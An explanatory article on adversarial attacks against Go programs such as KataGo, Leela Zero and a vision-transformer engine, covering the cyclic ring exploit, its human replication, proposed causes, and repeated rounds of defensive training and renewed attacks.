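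The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 12%) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5%, with a plausible range of about 1% to 8%). It won by capturing rings, as it did against KataGo. In two wins against Leela Zero that FAR AI lists on its website, the adversary finished with every point on the board, after 625 and 778 moves. The researchers had switched off resignation, so Leela Zero played on long after the games were lost.

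In the LessWrong discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one commenter objected that an attack with such low win rates had hardly transferred. They suggested that one program had a problem and that the result showed little about Go programs in general.

Tony Wang replied that even a 3.5% win rate is far too high for such a weak player. He compared it with winning 3.5% of games against the world's top human, who was then rated 3,828. The same Elo formula gives

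$$400 \log_{10} \frac{0.035}{0.965} \approx -576, \qquad 3{,}828 - 576 = 3{,}252$$

Wang estimated a rating of 3,245, which would put a player in the world's top 250. The adversary's 3.5% win rate against ELF, which is stronger than any human, implies a higher rating. Wang and colleagues estimate ELF's rating at 4,395 with 80,000 visits, which would put the adversary at about 3,820, close to the best human. But the adversary ranked around 17 kyu on KGS and lost to Wang, a novice.

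The small number of games does not make the objection valid. If the true win rate against ELF were only 1.2%, near the bottom of the plausible range, the same calculation against the top human would still give a professional-level rating of about 3,060. Gleave and colleagues add that even the best human players would struggle to win 1% of games against these programs. The commenter withdrew the objection.

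Wang's reply shows that Leela Zero and ELF both have the weakness, but not that this adversary is much of a threat to them. Wu pointed out that the adversary had optimised its play against KataGo and had not played the other two before. He thought an adversary trained against either program would probably beat it consistently.

The experienced Go player who had noted the adversary's blunders on LessWrong gave a more detailed explanation. Go programs misjudge the same final positions, but they choose differently among moves that look almost equally good. The adversary spends much of the game in a losing position, and any program can play a move that defeats the attack without detecting the threat. KataGo rarely plays such moves, but another program may do so by chance.

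Direct tests support the view that the programs share the misjudgement. Wu ran Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, another independent replication of AlphaZero, on selected positions with rings, and all three misjudged them badly, as KataGo did. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread started by RobertJasiek, Wu recalled doing these tests in about 2020 or 2021, when the weakness first came to light, though he was less sure about including MiniGo. If his dates are right, people knew that programs misjudged rings at least a year before the adversary learned to exploit the weakness.

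### Playing the trick by hand

Pelrine learned the attack by studying the adversary's game records and played without computer help. His main opponent was JBXKata005, a bot that ran a custom version of KataGo. It was ranked 9 dan on the KGS server and was the strongest bot available there at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. In the game he lost, according to *Human games*, he still captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

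He then beat the same bot after giving it three, five and finally nine handicap stones. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits a move. For the KataGo game he chose a newer network that Wu had trained for a tournament. The researchers expected this network to be at least as strong as the 2022 one.

Wang and colleagues describe his method in three steps:

1. Set up a small group inside the area where the program is strong, and let or lure the program into surrounding it with a ring.
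2. Surround the ring from outside.
3. Make the capture certain before the program notices the danger and defends.

The player must also hold enough of the rest of the board throughout the game for the capture to decide the result. Pelrine failed to do this in his one loss to the KGS bot. A player on the *Potential rank inflation on OGS* forum thread, who was experimenting against KataGo, killed a large group but still lost the game for the same reason.

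The win against KataGo at 100,000 visits followed the three steps closely. By move 36, Pelrine had placed his inner group near the top right. By move 95, he had arranged the surrounding stones so that filling the last gap in the ring was KataGo's best move. He had enclosed the ring by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210, when its stones in that part of the board could no longer escape.

KataGo could therefore complete its ring without blundering. Its mistake was failing to protect the ring afterwards. The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* advises players to start filling the ring's liberties even when the race looks impossible to win. It also warns that most readers won't manage the attack, because it requires solid Go skills.

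Pelrine took more risks against Leela Zero, at one point trying to surround the ring instead of playing a safe move that would have connected his own stones. Leela Zero could still have saved the ring by capturing one of the surrounding groups, but it did not detect the danger in time and resigned at move 199. In the nine-stone game against JBXKata005, the handicap stones surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the start, and his encirclement had many gaps. The bot failed to make its group safe or capture important stones, though either would have been easy.

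Wang and colleagues say that a professional who received nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or computer. In a July 2026 match against KataGo, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game and won the next two, as 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. He received a handicap of two stones, worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours plus extra time for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move, and he won the second game by only 4.5 points. The comparison with Pelrine's games is rough because KataGo had improved since then, but Shin needed a two-stone head start to win narrowly, while Pelrine won after giving nine stones.

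Pelrine's results also help explain the adversary's low win rates against other programs. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, while the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits. Nine games are few and the search settings differ, but the gap is large enough that weaknesses in the adversary's own play probably explain much of it. A person who understands the attack can adjust when a new opponent makes an unexpected move, whereas the adversary relies on its opponent playing like KataGo.

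These wins show that the attack can work for people with much less access than the researchers gave the adversary. Pelrine could not query JBXKata005's network and had only a few games to learn from. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could learn a trick on an open-source program and then use it against a private one. Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert could also repeat later attacks on defended versions of KataGo.

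### Which programs have lost to the attack

Other players soon copied the trick. Before the press reported Pelrine's games, a player on the Online Go Server forum posted a win against a KataGo bot that used 50 playouts a move. A commenter in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, apparently describing the same win, gives the player's rank as 5 kyu, a middling amateur level. That is fewer playouts than the 128 at which Wang and colleagues call the 2022 network superhuman, but a 5-kyu player would normally have no chance against the bot.

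Other reports are harder to assess. One poster in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* said people seemed to be using the strategy on Fox, a large Go server. Tony Wang pointed to a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili who appeared to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them a nine-stone handicap. The user had also posted a video in which KataGo and two strong Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt, misjudged positions with rings.

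Wang cautioned that the positions in the video didn't prove that anyone could beat Golaxy or FineArt from an empty board. A player must first get the program to build the ring, and programs differ in how readily they do so. People have since beaten FineArt with the attack, according to Wang and colleagues' published paper, which also lists human wins against ELF, Leela Zero and Sai, another open-source program. Gleave and colleagues link to example games against FineArt and Sai. Neither work reports a human win against Golaxy.

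| Program | Result against the trained adversary | Human wins with the attack | Misjudged rings in test positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 network | lost 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits | Pelrine and others, against various KataGo versions | yes |
| Leela Zero | lost 8 of 132 games | Pelrine and others | yes, in Wu's tests |
| ELF OpenGo | lost 5 of 142 games | yes | yes, in Wu's tests |
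| FineArt | not tested | yes | yes, in the Bilibili video |
| Sai | not tested | yes | no test reported |
| Golaxy | not tested | none reported | yes, in the Bilibili video |
| MiniGo | not tested | none reported | yes, in Wu's tests |

The wins against FineArt are notable because it normally beats professionals even when it gives them a head start. *Go Lives*, on Frank Lantz's newsletter, puts its win rate at around 90% in casual online games where the professional receives two stones. The paper gives no win rates for the human games against FineArt, Sai or ELF, so those games confirm that people can exploit these programs but don't show that they can do so as consistently as Pelrine did against the KGS bot.

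### How the press reported it

The Financial Times brought Pelrine's wins to the general public in February 2023. An extract republished by the American Go Association describes them as a comprehensive defeat of a top-ranked system and a surprise reversal of the computer's victory in 2016. Other outlets followed within days, and his record of 14 wins in 15 games became the standard figure. Not everyone understood which program had lost, and RobertJasiek started his forum thread partly to ask whether it was KataGo.

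Some of the coverage was misleading. The Asia Business Daily's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* called this the first human victory over a Go program since Lee Sedol won one game against AlphaGo in 2016, but the Online Go Server player had already reported a win, although against a program with less search. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* reported that Pelrine had used suggestions from another program, which could suggest that a computer had helped him during the games, when he had only studied that program's play beforehand.

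The Financial Times extract also called the flaw previously unknown, which conflicts with Wu's recollection of testing it in 2020 or 2021. The extract then claimed that most widely used AI systems, including ChatGPT, share the weakness. The Go experiments did not test any chatbot, and the weakness they found, a tendency to misjudge rings of stones, is specific to Go. At most, the claim could mean that other systems also fail on unusual inputs.

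The Asia Business Daily quoted Adam Gleave as saying that KataGo's weaknesses had been surprisingly easy to find, but the team had nearly cancelled the successful training run.

People on LessWrong also argued about whether this was a human victory. One commenter thought it misleading to call it one, because a program had found the strategy using a substantial fraction of KataGo's training compute and Pelrine had only carried it out. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compared this to ordinary preparation in chess. A player who uses a computer to find a flaw in Magnus Carlsen's favourite opening and then beats him with it still gets the win. Pelrine also had to adapt a general idea to new positions, which takes more than memorising moves.

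Commenters on Gleave and colleagues' post disagreed about whether people could have found the attack without a computer. One guessed that 100 good players, testing 1,000 ideas between them, would have found it within ten weeks. Another replied that enthusiasts had been playing against open-source programs for about six years without finding it. Wu's account suggests both were partly right. People had noticed that programs misjudge rings, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had used this to win games before their adversary did.

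## Finding the cause, and testing whether another kind of network removes it

Several teams built their Go programs independently, yet the programs misjudge rings of stones in the same way, which suggests a common cause. The open-source programs all use convolutional networks and train them by self-play, as AlphaZero did, and the closed Chinese programs FineArt and Golaxy probably do too. David Wu, KataGo's creator, thinks both features contribute, because convolutional networks easily learn a faulty way of counting liberties and self-play produces too few rings to correct it.

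### Counting the same liberties more than once

Wu gave this explanation in the LessWrong discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Wu compared the spread of information through a convolutional network to a game of telephone, in which a message travels only from neighbour to neighbour. To count the liberties of a long group, the network has to gather information over dozens of layers.

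One easy way to do this is to add each stone's own liberties to the count arriving from one side and pass the total to the other side. In Wu's example, a stone receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour and has an empty point to its north, so it passes a count of four to the west. Counts travel from west to east in the same way.

Wu gave no formula, but a simple version of his idea is

$$m_{i\to j}^{(t+1)} = e_i + \sum_{k \neq j} m_{k\to i}^{(t)}$$

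Here $m_{i\to j}^{(t)}$ is the count that stone $i$ passes to its neighbour $j$ at step $t$, starting from zero, and $e_i$ is the number of liberties assigned to stone $i$, with each empty point assigned to only one stone. The sum covers stone $i$'s neighbours of the same colour other than $j$. A stone's estimate of the whole group's liberties is $e_i$ plus all the counts arriving from its neighbours.

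In an invented example, twelve black stones form the outline of a 4×4 square around three white stones and one empty point. This ring has six liberties, the empty point inside and five points outside. Every second stone in the ring has one of these liberties, and no two stones share one. Replacing a corner stone that has no liberty with a white stone opens the ring, but the white stones inside still cannot escape because stones connect only along the grid lines. The black group still has six liberties. The table gives the estimate at the opposite corner for the closed ring and the open one.

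| Steps | Estimate with the ring open | Estimate with the ring closed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 24 | 6 | 24 |
| 36 | 6 | 36 |

The counts stop at the two ends of the open group, but in the closed ring they keep going round and add the same liberties again on every circuit. The network cannot avoid this by stopping after six steps, because a long chain of stones may need 30 or more.

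A player who thinks a ring has 24 liberties when it has six sees no need to defend it, and an error of that size would decide a capturing race. KataGo's hand-coded inputs give the network the correct count only for groups with three liberties or fewer, by which point it is often too late to save the ring.

To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones and empty points it had already included. Wu points out that programmers often make the same mistake in code that explores connected points. If they forget to record which points the code has visited, it works on branching shapes but fails on loops. The faulty method needs less memory and gives the right answer for almost every group in ordinary play, so training puts little pressure on the network to replace it.

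The ring of stones around a one-point eye is small enough for a few layers to process at once, and such eyes are extremely common. But Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only once every few years and usually makes the Go news.

Wu's main evidence comes from editing positions that KataGo misjudged. He broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded and preserved the other important features. KataGo judged the edited positions correctly. When the ring was closed, it made the mistake whether most of the liberties were outside the ring or shared with the inner group.

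The essay's author doubted that Wu's theory fully explained the error, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supported his theory, since KataGo fails only when there is a large loop. Another reader took the essay to mean that KataGo mistakes the living group inside the ring for a dead one. Wu's edits are evidence against this being the full explanation, because they removed the error while leaving the inner group surrounded.

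The edits are good evidence that the closed loop causes the misjudgement, but they don't show that the network counts liberties twice. It might, for example, have learned to treat any group with a large enclosed area as safe. Wu acknowledged that he had no direct confirmation, but he was more than 70% confident that his general explanation was right, even if some details were wrong. He thought that convolutional networks tend to learn a local method, and that there are too few rings in their training for them to learn a better one.

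Tseng and colleagues describe Wu's proposal more broadly, as a local rule that judges whether a group is alive but fails on larger groups. Wu's own version is more specific and easier to test, since it predicts that a large group without a loop should cause no errors.

### Where a ring changes the network's calculations

Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside KataGo by comparing its activations, the numbers that each layer computes. Each layer of the 2022 network has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board.

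They prepared three pairs of nearly identical positions. One position in each pair contained a complete ring, and in the other the ring was broken or unfinished. They built one pair by hand, took another from a game a team member had played against KataGo, and adapted the third from one of the adversary's games. To make the second position in a pair, they swapped the colours of one or two stones or moved a stone by one point. These changes didn't affect the best move or the fate of any group, and they altered the score by at most a point. Many KataGo networks still evaluated the two positions very differently in the first two pairs.

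In a fourth pair, used as a control, the ring was already broken in both positions. The researchers ran the networks without search, so any difference in evaluation came from the networks themselves.

In the 2022 network, two or three channels in layer 26 changed across the entire board when the ring was closed, and no earlier layer showed a comparable pattern. The same channels changed in all three pairs, though less strongly in the pair where the ring was alive. They showed nothing unusual in the control pair, so an arbitrary one-stone change was not enough to affect them.

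The researchers also compared nine versions of KataGo from before and after its developers began training it on positions with rings. They gave each version the same ring position and measured how far its activations differed from those of the 2022 network. The most recent version, which had the most of this training, differed little up to about layer 11, but the difference became pronounced around layer 16 and especially from layer 21 onwards. At layer 26, the largest differences were in the channels that had reacted to closing the ring. Versions without the new training differed much less from the 2022 network, so longer training alone does not explain the change.

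The results show where the misjudgement becomes visible, but not where it starts. Wang and colleagues note that the differences between versions begin several layers before layer 26, so the channels there may not be the root cause. They suggest studying these channels further and perhaps making targeted changes to them. If resetting the channels to their values for a broken ring made KataGo judge the closed ring correctly, that would show that the error passes through them.

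The channels may reflect an estimate of who is winning that the network has already computed, although nobody has tested this. They changed over the whole board, whereas a miscount of one group's liberties would probably show up along that group. Their sign also depended on whose turn it was, and they changed least in the pair where the ring was alive and KataGo really was winning.

The differences appear late, which fits Wu's theory, since a count needs many layers to travel round a large ring. But any method of recognising such a large shape would also need many layers, so this doesn't favour his theory over other theories.

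To confirm double counting, researchers would have to find a liberty count inside the network and show that it is too high for a closed ring. In the LessWrong discussion, a researcher who had studied Leela Zero's policy network thought it would probably not be hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works, but mentioned a group that had made little progress on a problem related to liberty counting.

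### A Go program without convolutions

If convolutions cause the flaw, a program without them should not have it. When Wu proposed his theory, he said that he knew of nobody who had tried a transformer in Go and that the result could go either way. Tseng and colleagues then trained a program without convolutions, using a vision transformer, which divides an image, here the Go board, into small patches. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets any patch draw directly on information from any other. A stone in one corner can therefore affect the calculation for the opposite corner in a single step.

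Each patch covered 2×2 points. The researchers changed only the main body of the network and kept KataGo's inputs, outputs and search. They trained the network entirely on self-play games, because it might have inherited the flaw from games by convolutional programs. They started with 4 layers, then moved to 8 and finally 16, training each larger network first on the smaller ones' games. Training took 563 V100 GPU-days in total.

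The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network. A small convolutional program trained in the same way reached about the strength of the 8-layer transformer with a fifth as many parameters. The final transformer needed a lot of search to reach the level of the best humans. Tseng and colleagues estimated its rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits a move and 3,974 with 65,536. The highest rating any human had reached by May 2024 was 3,877. The project's web page *Vision transformer* gives 3,877 as the program's rating at 32,768 visits, apparently by mistake.

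These estimates come from games against KataGo networks, so the researchers also tested the program against people. It played 1,000 ranked games on the KGS server and reached ninth place, although strong professionals rarely play on KGS. It then played three games against professionals, using 65,536 visits on 64 parallel threads, settings that lower its estimated rating to 3,848.

The program beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, by 12 points. It lost its first game against Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, after misplaying the Flying Dagger opening. Li agreed to avoid that opening in a rematch, and the program won by 4 points. Li had only five minutes plus overtime in each game. Two wins out of three under these conditions support the claim that the program plays at a strong professional level but are weak evidence that it is superhuman.

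The original cyclic adversary had never played a transformer, but it won 2.5% of its games against the new transformer program at 512 visits, close to its 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Because the adversary is such a weak player, even this low win rate again suggests that the programs share a weakness.

Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the transformer, which at first played without search and then with more search in stages, up to 2,048 visits. The resulting adversary won 78% of its games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, 32 times as much search as it had faced in training. This training took 409 GPU-days, on top of the 2,223 used to train the original adversary. Training the transformer itself took 563, so the experiment shows that an attack exists but not that one can be found with little compute.

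The new adversary still wins by capturing rings. It tends to build a small group inside the ring and leave very little open space on the board. In one game described on *Vision transformer*, the adversary claimed the centre at move 17, and the program completed a ring around it at move 248. The program captured the group inside, but the adversary played back into the space and built another. By move 283 the ring could not be saved, and the adversary captured it at move 335. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits with a cyclic attack.

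The new adversary had trained only against the transformer, but the convolutional program trained for comparison was also highly vulnerable to it, so the attack is not specific to transformers. Both programs became vulnerable early in training, and their vulnerability showed no sign of falling as they grew stronger. The convolutional program became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust at the same level of skill.

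The researchers conclude that making the transformer slightly deeper than its sixteen layers would not help, though they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would. If sixteen layers were too few to judge a ring that covers much of the board, the transformer should do better on small boards, where a ring takes less work to analyse. But it was still highly vulnerable on 13×13 boards, and the researchers built an 11×11 position with a ring that it badly misjudged even with 512 visits.

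Tseng and colleagues also conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a program can have the weakness without convolutions. KataGo's convolutional network may still have learned the flaw in the way Wu described.

The faulty count Wu proposes could also arise in a transformer. Attention lets distant points exchange information directly, but the network still has to work out which stones belong to the same group. It may do this by following connections from neighbour to neighbour over several layers, and so could make the same mistake on a loop. A correct method would still be harder to learn and would help in very few training games. The transformer result therefore weakens the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolutions, but not the part that depends on rare data.

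### Too few rings to learn from

With convolutions ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, though they allow that deep learning more generally could be the problem. In self-play, a program's only opponent has the same strength and judges positions the same way. They suggest that this discourages exploration and can leave the program with a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails badly on rings.

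Self-play training has difficulty correcting a misjudgement that both sides share. Suppose both copies of KataGo wrongly evaluate a certain ring as safe. Its owner doesn't defend it, and the opponent doesn't spend dozens of moves surrounding it. The ring survives, and the network learns from the result that such rings are safe. It would learn otherwise only if the opponent captured the ring, which neither copy predicts.

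KataGo's later training gives some support to this explanation. Its developers began starting a small share of self-play games from positions with rings, and Wu reported that the network's judgement of many such positions changed dramatically within two months. He inferred that rings had been much rarer in earlier training, too rare for the network to learn from them. The change also shows that a convolutional network can learn to judge at least some rings correctly. But some kinds of ring were harder to learn than others, and the network was still improving when Wu wrote.

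The transformer lost a game in the Flying Dagger, an opening where early versions of KataGo had also gone wrong. Tseng and colleagues did not have the training positions that Wu had used to fix KataGo's play there. Two different kinds of network therefore seem to have developed the same weakness because self-play had not taught them the right moves. One game is weak evidence, but it is a second case in which changing the kind of network did not remove a flaw.

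The two explanations are compatible, because the network and the training could both be at fault. One commenter on LessWrong imagined a convolutional network that cannot recognise rings in general. After losing to rings in the top left corner, it might learn to play cautiously there. An attacker would then build rings in the top right, and the network would learn to avoid those and forget what it had learned about the top left. Self-play or adversarial training could continue like this indefinitely, because the network would keep learning responses to particular rings instead of the general concept.

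Later evidence from an attempt to combine convolutions with transformers suggests that self-play is not essential either, because networks trained on human games can also misjudge rings.

### Mixing convolutional and transformer layers

Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, designed ResTNet, a network that alternates between convolutional blocks, which handle local patterns well, and transformer blocks, which can combine information from the whole board. In tests on 9×9 boards, the best arrangement repeated a sequence of two convolutional blocks and one transformer block. It won 60.8% of games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 54.6% for a purely convolutional network and 39.9% for a pure transformer. The weak result for the pure transformer agrees with Tseng and colleagues' experience.

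For the full board, they compared a 10-block convolutional network with a 10-block ResTNet that contained three transformer blocks. To save computing, they trained both on a million games by strong human players instead of by self-play. They then gave both networks positions from 24 games in which the cyclic adversary had got KataGo to build a ring.

Each network predicted who would own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. Since the correct answer is always −1 or 1, a network that answered 0 everywhere would have an average squared error of 1. On the rings, the convolutional network's error was 2.58, so it was confidently wrong about many of the stones. ResTNet's error was much lower, at 1.07, but still no better than answering 0 everywhere.

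Both networks also played the original cyclic adversary from these 24 positions, with the ring already on the board. Each network played 30 games from every position, or 720 in total. The attack succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against ResTNet.

ResTNet was also slightly stronger in general. Against another set of small KataGo networks, it won 60.9% of games and the convolutional network won 53.6%, a difference of about 50 Elo points. This seems too small to explain why the attack succeeded only a third as often, so the transformer blocks probably helped the network evaluate rings.

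A separate test on ladders, which like rings can depend on stones far apart on the board, supports the same conclusion. Ju and colleagues froze each trained network and added a small output that learned to predict whether a fleeing group would escape. Its accuracy was 59.15% with the convolutional network and 80.01% with ResTNet, so ResTNet had learned more about these long sequences of moves.

The convolutional network had learned only from human games, so its confident errors suggest that a program can misjudge rings without ever playing against itself. Large, endangered rings are very rare in both human games and self-play. The result therefore fits Wu's emphasis on scarce data better than the view that self-play itself is to blame. However, these were small networks, and a weak program may misjudge difficult positions for other reasons.

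Ju and colleagues also studied ResTNet's attention maps, which show how much the calculation for one point draws on each other point. In one map, attention focuses on white stones across the board that survive to the end of the game. In another, it links stones that can escape by connecting to a distant stone. The maps suggest that ResTNet uses information from far away, but they don't show how it counts the liberties of a ring or whether it sometimes counts them twice.

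Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, adapted from a podcast, lists circular groups among the problems that Go programs still struggle with. KataGo's public run has since switched to transformers, but neither Tseng's experiment nor Ju's covers those networks.

Ju and colleagues tested ResTNet only against the original adversary, which had learned to beat KataGo, and left other adversarial strategies to future work. Their results therefore show that ResTNet handles a known attack better, but not that it would withstand an attacker trained to beat it. Tseng's transformer also looked fairly safe against the original adversary, losing only 2.5% of its games at 512 visits. After the adversary had trained against it, the transformer lost 78% of its games, even with 128 times as much search.

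## Patching the known attack and attacking again

Long before KataGo moved to transformers, its developers tried a more direct repair. They kept the convolutional network and trained it on more positions containing rings. Tseng and colleagues call this positional adversarial training. New attackers beat three successive versions of the repaired KataGo.

### Practice games that start from a ring

In December 2022, soon after the discovery of the cyclic adversary, KataGo's training run added hand-written starting positions that imitate the adversary's strategy and used them for 0.08% of its self-play games. KataGo plays both sides from these positions as usual and learns from the result.

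In ordinary self-play, neither copy of KataGo attacks a ring that both consider safe. But if the ring is already nearly surrounded when the game starts, the capture may be only a few moves away, and the search can find it. The network then learns from a game in which the ring died. In another game from the same position, the owner may defend in time, so the network also learns from a game in which a very similar ring lived.

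Go players online kept finding other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged. David Wu added these too, and the share of such games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

The extra training took very little compute. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training used about 18,400 GPU-days between the last network before the repair and the network of May 2024. If the 0.08% to 0.3% of games that started from a ring took as much compute per game as the others, they used between 15 and 55 GPU-days. Training the original cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues conclude more generally that defending against a fixed attack takes little compute compared with finding one.

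The repair appeared to work, and the paper reports that the defended program never lost to the original adversary. Even a perfect record leaves some uncertainty. Suppose the adversary loses 400 test games out of 400. The highest win rate $p$ that is still reasonably consistent with this result satisfies

$$(1-p)^{400} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{400} = 0.75\%$$

The adversary would have less than a 5% chance of losing every game if its true win rate were above 0.75%. This limit applies only to that adversary, which had learned to beat the 2022 network and could not adapt to the new one. More games would lower the limit, but they would not measure how well an attacker trained against the repaired network would do.

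### New ring attacks

Wang and colleagues trained the first such attacker by continuing the original cyclic adversary's training against KataGo's May 2023 network, which had received five months of the new training. The resulting adversary won 47% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues used this May 2023 adversary as the starting point for two more. They trained the first, the "continuous" adversary, against the strongest KataGo network of December 2023. In February 2024, Wu added positions from that adversary's games to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained the second, the "big" adversary, which beat the network of May 2024.

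| Adversary | KataGo network | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits | Total GPU-days | GPU-days beyond its starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | May 2023 | 47% | – | 3,378 | 1,155 |
| Continuous | December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 4,476 | 1,098 |
| Big | May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 3,671 | 293 |

Training the three adversaries, including all the earlier adversaries each one built on, took 13%, 13% and 9% of the compute used to train the corresponding KataGo network.

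The last column is relevant to an attacker who already has a working attack. Starting from the May 2023 adversary, the researchers needed only 293 more GPU-days, or 0.7% of the victim network's own training compute, to beat a network that had trained on rings for well over a year. Training the continuous adversary from the same starting point took nearly four times as much compute, but the researchers had raised its victim's strength in smaller steps, so the difference does not show that the later network was easier to attack.

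All three adversaries win by capturing rings. The project's web page *Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which the continuous adversary beat KataGo at 65,536 visits. The adversary claimed an area in the centre, which KataGo had loosely surrounded by move 98. KataGo could still have saved its ring at move 210, but played elsewhere and lost it at move 217. The attack still wins or loses by large margins. In the ten sample games on the page, the adversary won three by more than 115 points each and lost the other seven by more than 180.

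The big adversary gets KataGo to build a larger, longer ring. In one of its games, also at 65,536 visits, the adversary spent more than 50 moves playing around the unfinished ring and elsewhere before starting to surround it in earnest. It also connected some of its outer stones, which gave them more liberties. This probably forced KataGo to search further ahead to see the danger while it could still escape. KataGo made its fatal mistake at move 198, when it closed the ring, and the adversary captured the ring at move 233.

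The paper's introduction reports that further training raised the original adversary's win rate against the defended program from 0% back up to 92%, using 8% of the compute spent on the defence. It does not name the network or the number of visits, and the paper's table of main results contains no matching figure. The highest win rate in that table for a ring attack on a repaired KataGo network is 75%, at 4,096 visits. Since these attacks succeed less often when KataGo searches more deeply, the 92% probably comes from a test with fewer visits. It should not be compared with the 56% at 65,536 visits.

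### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for weaknesses unrelated to rings. To encourage a different strategy, they started from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it came to rely on rings. They trained it against the December 2023 network, and it learned to make KataGo give away two stones for no reason. This "gift" adversary won 91% of its games against the network at 512 visits, eight times the number at which the researchers consider that network superhuman. Training the adversary took 1,865 GPU-days in total, or 6% of the compute used to train the network.

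Go players call the pattern behind the attack "sending two, returning one". In an invented example, three points, $a$, $b$ and $c$, lie in a row beside a black group that White has surrounded. White has a stone on $b$. The other points next to $a$ and $b$ all hold black stones, and the other points next to $c$ all hold white ones.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with White to move | empty | white | empty |
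| White plays $a$ | white | white | empty |
| Black plays $c$ and captures two stones | empty | empty | black |
| White plays $b$ and captures one stone | empty | white | empty |

The last position is identical to the first, so positional superko forbids White's recapture. White must play elsewhere, and Black then fills $b$, which turns $a$ into an eye. If the black group already has one other eye, it now has two and lives.

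White had no reason to play $a$. Under situational superko, White could recapture, because the repeated position would have Black to move instead of White. But recapturing would only restore the original position, so White would still gain nothing.

*Positional adversarial training* follows one such game. KataGo, playing White, estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. The adversary then played stones in KataGo's territory that KataGo could have captured with correct play. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, and did so repeatedly afterwards without harm. At move 263, the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, so that another gift there would save the adversary's whole group.

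KataGo made that mistake at move 344. The adversary captured the two stones, the superko rule stopped KataGo from retaking, and the adversary secured its second eye at move 347. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

The mistake is surprising because KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its input marks the moves that superko forbids. However, the input marks a move only once it is forbidden. When KataGo evaluates giving the stones away, the recapture is still two moves away, so the network has to predict that the rule will apply.

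It apparently has not learned to do so. In the LessWrong discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, one commenter suggested that the attack might push the disaster too far ahead for KataGo to see. Wu disagreed, describing the problem as a blind spot only two or three moves deep that affects both the policy and the value outputs. When he changed the superko rule in the network's input, its predictions for these positions did not change.

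Wu's best guess is that the network has overgeneralised. The choice of superko rule matters in very few positions. Similar shapes are fairly common in real games, but the moves usually come in a different order and the gift does no harm. The network's training data therefore contains many examples in which the shape is safe and very few in which it is not.

Like the ring attack, the gift attack exploits a rare exception to a rule of thumb. But it is much less of a threat to a program that searches deeply. Its consequences appear within a few moves, so search can find them more easily than it can find the capture of a large ring, and the adversary's win rate falls faster as KataGo's visits increase. The attack as the researchers found it also requires the positional superko rule.

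In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift and continuous adversaries' games to KataGo's training. The paper's main results include no games between the gift adversary and the May 2024 network, so they do not show whether the added training fixed the problem.

### Repeating the new attacks by hand

Kellin Pelrine learned all three of Tseng's attacks on the official networks and used each to beat the December 2023 network. The amount of search he could overcome varied a great deal:

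| Attack | KataGo's visits in Pelrine's win | Earlier attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | 1 | several failures at 256 and 512 visits |
| Continuous | 512 | more than 20 |
| Big | 4,096 | 2 |

When Pelrine tried the gift attack, he could build the right shapes and keep the rest of the board stable, but KataGo never offered the stones. The researchers suspect that the other moves on the board must have just the right value for the attack to work. If KataGo rates a move elsewhere much higher, it plays that move instead of making the gift. If it searches the local area too much, it finds the danger. A trained adversary can learn this balance over many games, but it is hard for a person to judge.

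The continuous attack was difficult because Pelrine repeatedly built and surrounded a ring, only for KataGo to save it at the last moment. He eventually won by adding a second threat. At move 277, he threatened to cut off a line of stones attached to the ring, and the same move filled some of the ring's liberties. If KataGo had connected the line, it would have lost the entire ring. It let him capture the line instead, which was not yet a mistake, because it could still save the ring by capturing part of his inner group. It then played elsewhere and lost the ring as well.

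Pelrine's explanation for this success is that the last threat before the capture should look like an ordinary valuable move. Cutting off the line would have been natural even for a player with no interest in the ring.

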